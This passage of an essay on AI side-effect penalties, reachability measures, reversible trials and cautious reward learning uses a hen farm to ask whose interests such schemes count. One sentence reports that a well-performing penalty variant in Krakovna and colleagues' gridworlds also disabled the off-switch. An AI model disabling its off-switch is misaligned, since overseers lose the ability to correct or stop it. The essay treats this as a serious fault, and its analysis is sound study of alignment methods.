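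A high coefficient can also lead the machine to restrict other people. In another example from the paper, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the machine goes around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence to keep a third agent out, because it now counts the owner's 20-point loss as 200. The third agent then has to take the longer path too.

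In the 2021 paper, "others" include passive processes such as climate and waterways. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same formulas to "other (human) agents". The formulas in either paper could include hens, so the mathematics doesn't determine whom to count.

The 2024 paper also describes ways to combine different parties' interests fairly, such as counting only the worst-off party, giving more weight to those doing badly, or holding a vote. Fair rules can make the list of parties matter even more. If only the worst-off party counted, the hens would get complete priority if they were on the list and had the lowest score, but they would count for nothing if they were left off the list. If the parties voted, someone would have to vote on the hens' behalf.

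*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) argues that the list should contain every sentient being. It criticises coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had much longer to think. Supporters of the proposal can reply that if animals matter, people would realise this under those conditions, and the AI would protect them.

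Moret answers by imagining an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. These people might come to care equally about everyone else after ideal reflection, but few people would accept the risk that they wouldn't. He thinks the risk is greater for animals, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already cause immense suffering on farms for a small benefit. He calls his alternative sentientist coherent extrapolated volition. He doesn't claim that developers should definitely try to build it, because other considerations might outweigh the reasons in its favour.

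His comparison won't persuade someone who thinks that moral importance is whatever humans would value after ideal reflection. On that view, animals would already have all the protection they are owed. The proposal is also hard to apply to a hen. A hen that knew more and could think for much longer would be a very different creature, and its wishes might be a poor guide to what is good for hens. Giving weight to hens' welfare may be easier than extrapolating their wishes, but then people have to decide what that welfare consists of.

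Moret accepts that people must make such decisions. Following earlier work by Seth Baum, he argues that designers can't leave the AI to work out whose interests count, how to identify them and how to combine them.

### Caution that can end

Another approach is to be cautious only about changes that people couldn't undo. The reachability measures can do this if they ignore how long a reversal takes. Suppose the machine replaces a row of cages but keeps the old ones in storage and could put them back in 30 steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the deviation under the unreachability penalty is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 0.26. Without discounting, the deviation is zero, so a reversible trial of the aviary carries no penalty.

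This has some experimental support. Undiscounted relative reachability with an inaction baseline was among the best-performing combinations in the sushi, vase and box worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built. But the version that did well counted only losses of reachability, and it was also one of the versions that disabled the off-switch, which is a serious fault in a scheme that depends on people being able to reconsider.

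Ignoring time also makes too many changes count as reversible. If a forest would eventually grow back, an undiscounted measure treats clearing it as harmless, even though the animals that live there would die long before then. A designer therefore has to decide how quickly a reversal must happen, and whether replacing the dead animals with new ones counts as a reversal.

The querying method can also allow temporary changes. Zhang and colleagues describe "revertible" features, such as a door that the robot may open if it closes the door before finishing. Owners who wouldn't let a machine scrap their cages might let it try an aviary on those terms.

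Such trials can be worthwhile even when a permanent change would be a bad gamble. Suppose a farm has 100 sheds, and converting a shed to an aviary is equally likely to make its hens better off by 3 units a year or worse off by 4, with the same result in every shed. Converting them all permanently for ten years has an expected value of 100 × 10 × (−0.5) = −500. Trying one shed for a year has an expected value of −0.5. If the trial goes well, converting all the sheds for the other nine years gains 2,700. There is a one-in-two chance of that, so the trial is worth about 1,350, compared with zero for leaving everything as it is.

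But this calculation includes the hens' welfare. If the owners measure only eggs and costs, the aviary costs more whether the hens do better or worse, and the trial's results will favor going back to cages.

Caution could also fade as the machine learns. In the tests of *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, the cautious agent earned much less than an ordinary one while it was unsure of the reward. The gap closed once it had learned the reward, so nobody had to decide when caution should end. The paper also notes that, in the meantime, an agent with a very strong aversion to uncertainty might choose a harmful action whose reward is certain over a good action whose reward is uncertain. For example, it might keep birds in a familiar cage rather than move them to an untried aviary.

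In addition, the agent's uncertainty is about what the designer wants. If she doesn't care about hens, the agent's caution fades as it becomes sure of this, and it would then be free to crowd the cages. If nobody had learned anything about the hens in the meantime, waiting would have had no option value for them.

People could review the baseline at fixed intervals. If they decided that a farm with aviaries should be the new baseline, each row of cages would count as a deviation, and a penalty on all deviations would give the machine a reason to replace the cages. The new baseline would also undo the effect of treating the farm's normal operation as harmless.

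The result depends on who conducts the review. If the two kinds of owner in the earlier calculation each reviewed the farm three times, the indifferent owners would have about a 39% chance of choosing cages over a barn every time, and those who counted the hens' suffering would have about a 0.2% chance. More frequent reviews would give the hens more chances, but the reviewers would still favour whatever they already care about. An independent reviewer with a duty to speak for the hens would protect them better, but only people who had already decided that hens matter would appoint one.

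### The judgements come back

The hedge was originally attractive because nobody would have to say what was valuable, and each repair gives up part of that advantage. Somebody has to choose whom to ask, which gains to leave unpenalised, whose prospects to count, or when caution should end. In *Why current language models should align*, the animal advocacy organisation Animal Ethics similarly argues that the methods companies use to train language models differ technically but all include value judgements, because someone has to determine what counts as harm.

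The repairs make the outcome depend more on whether people have judged correctly, though blanket caution was not neutral either. Suppose a designer gives hens a proper weight, removes the general penalty and forgets about badgers. The machine may clear the badgers' wood to make room for a larger aviary. If she keeps the general penalty and makes an exception for the cages, the badgers keep their wood. But if the farm's present routine harms other animals she has forgotten, they will have to wait until someone makes an exception for them too.
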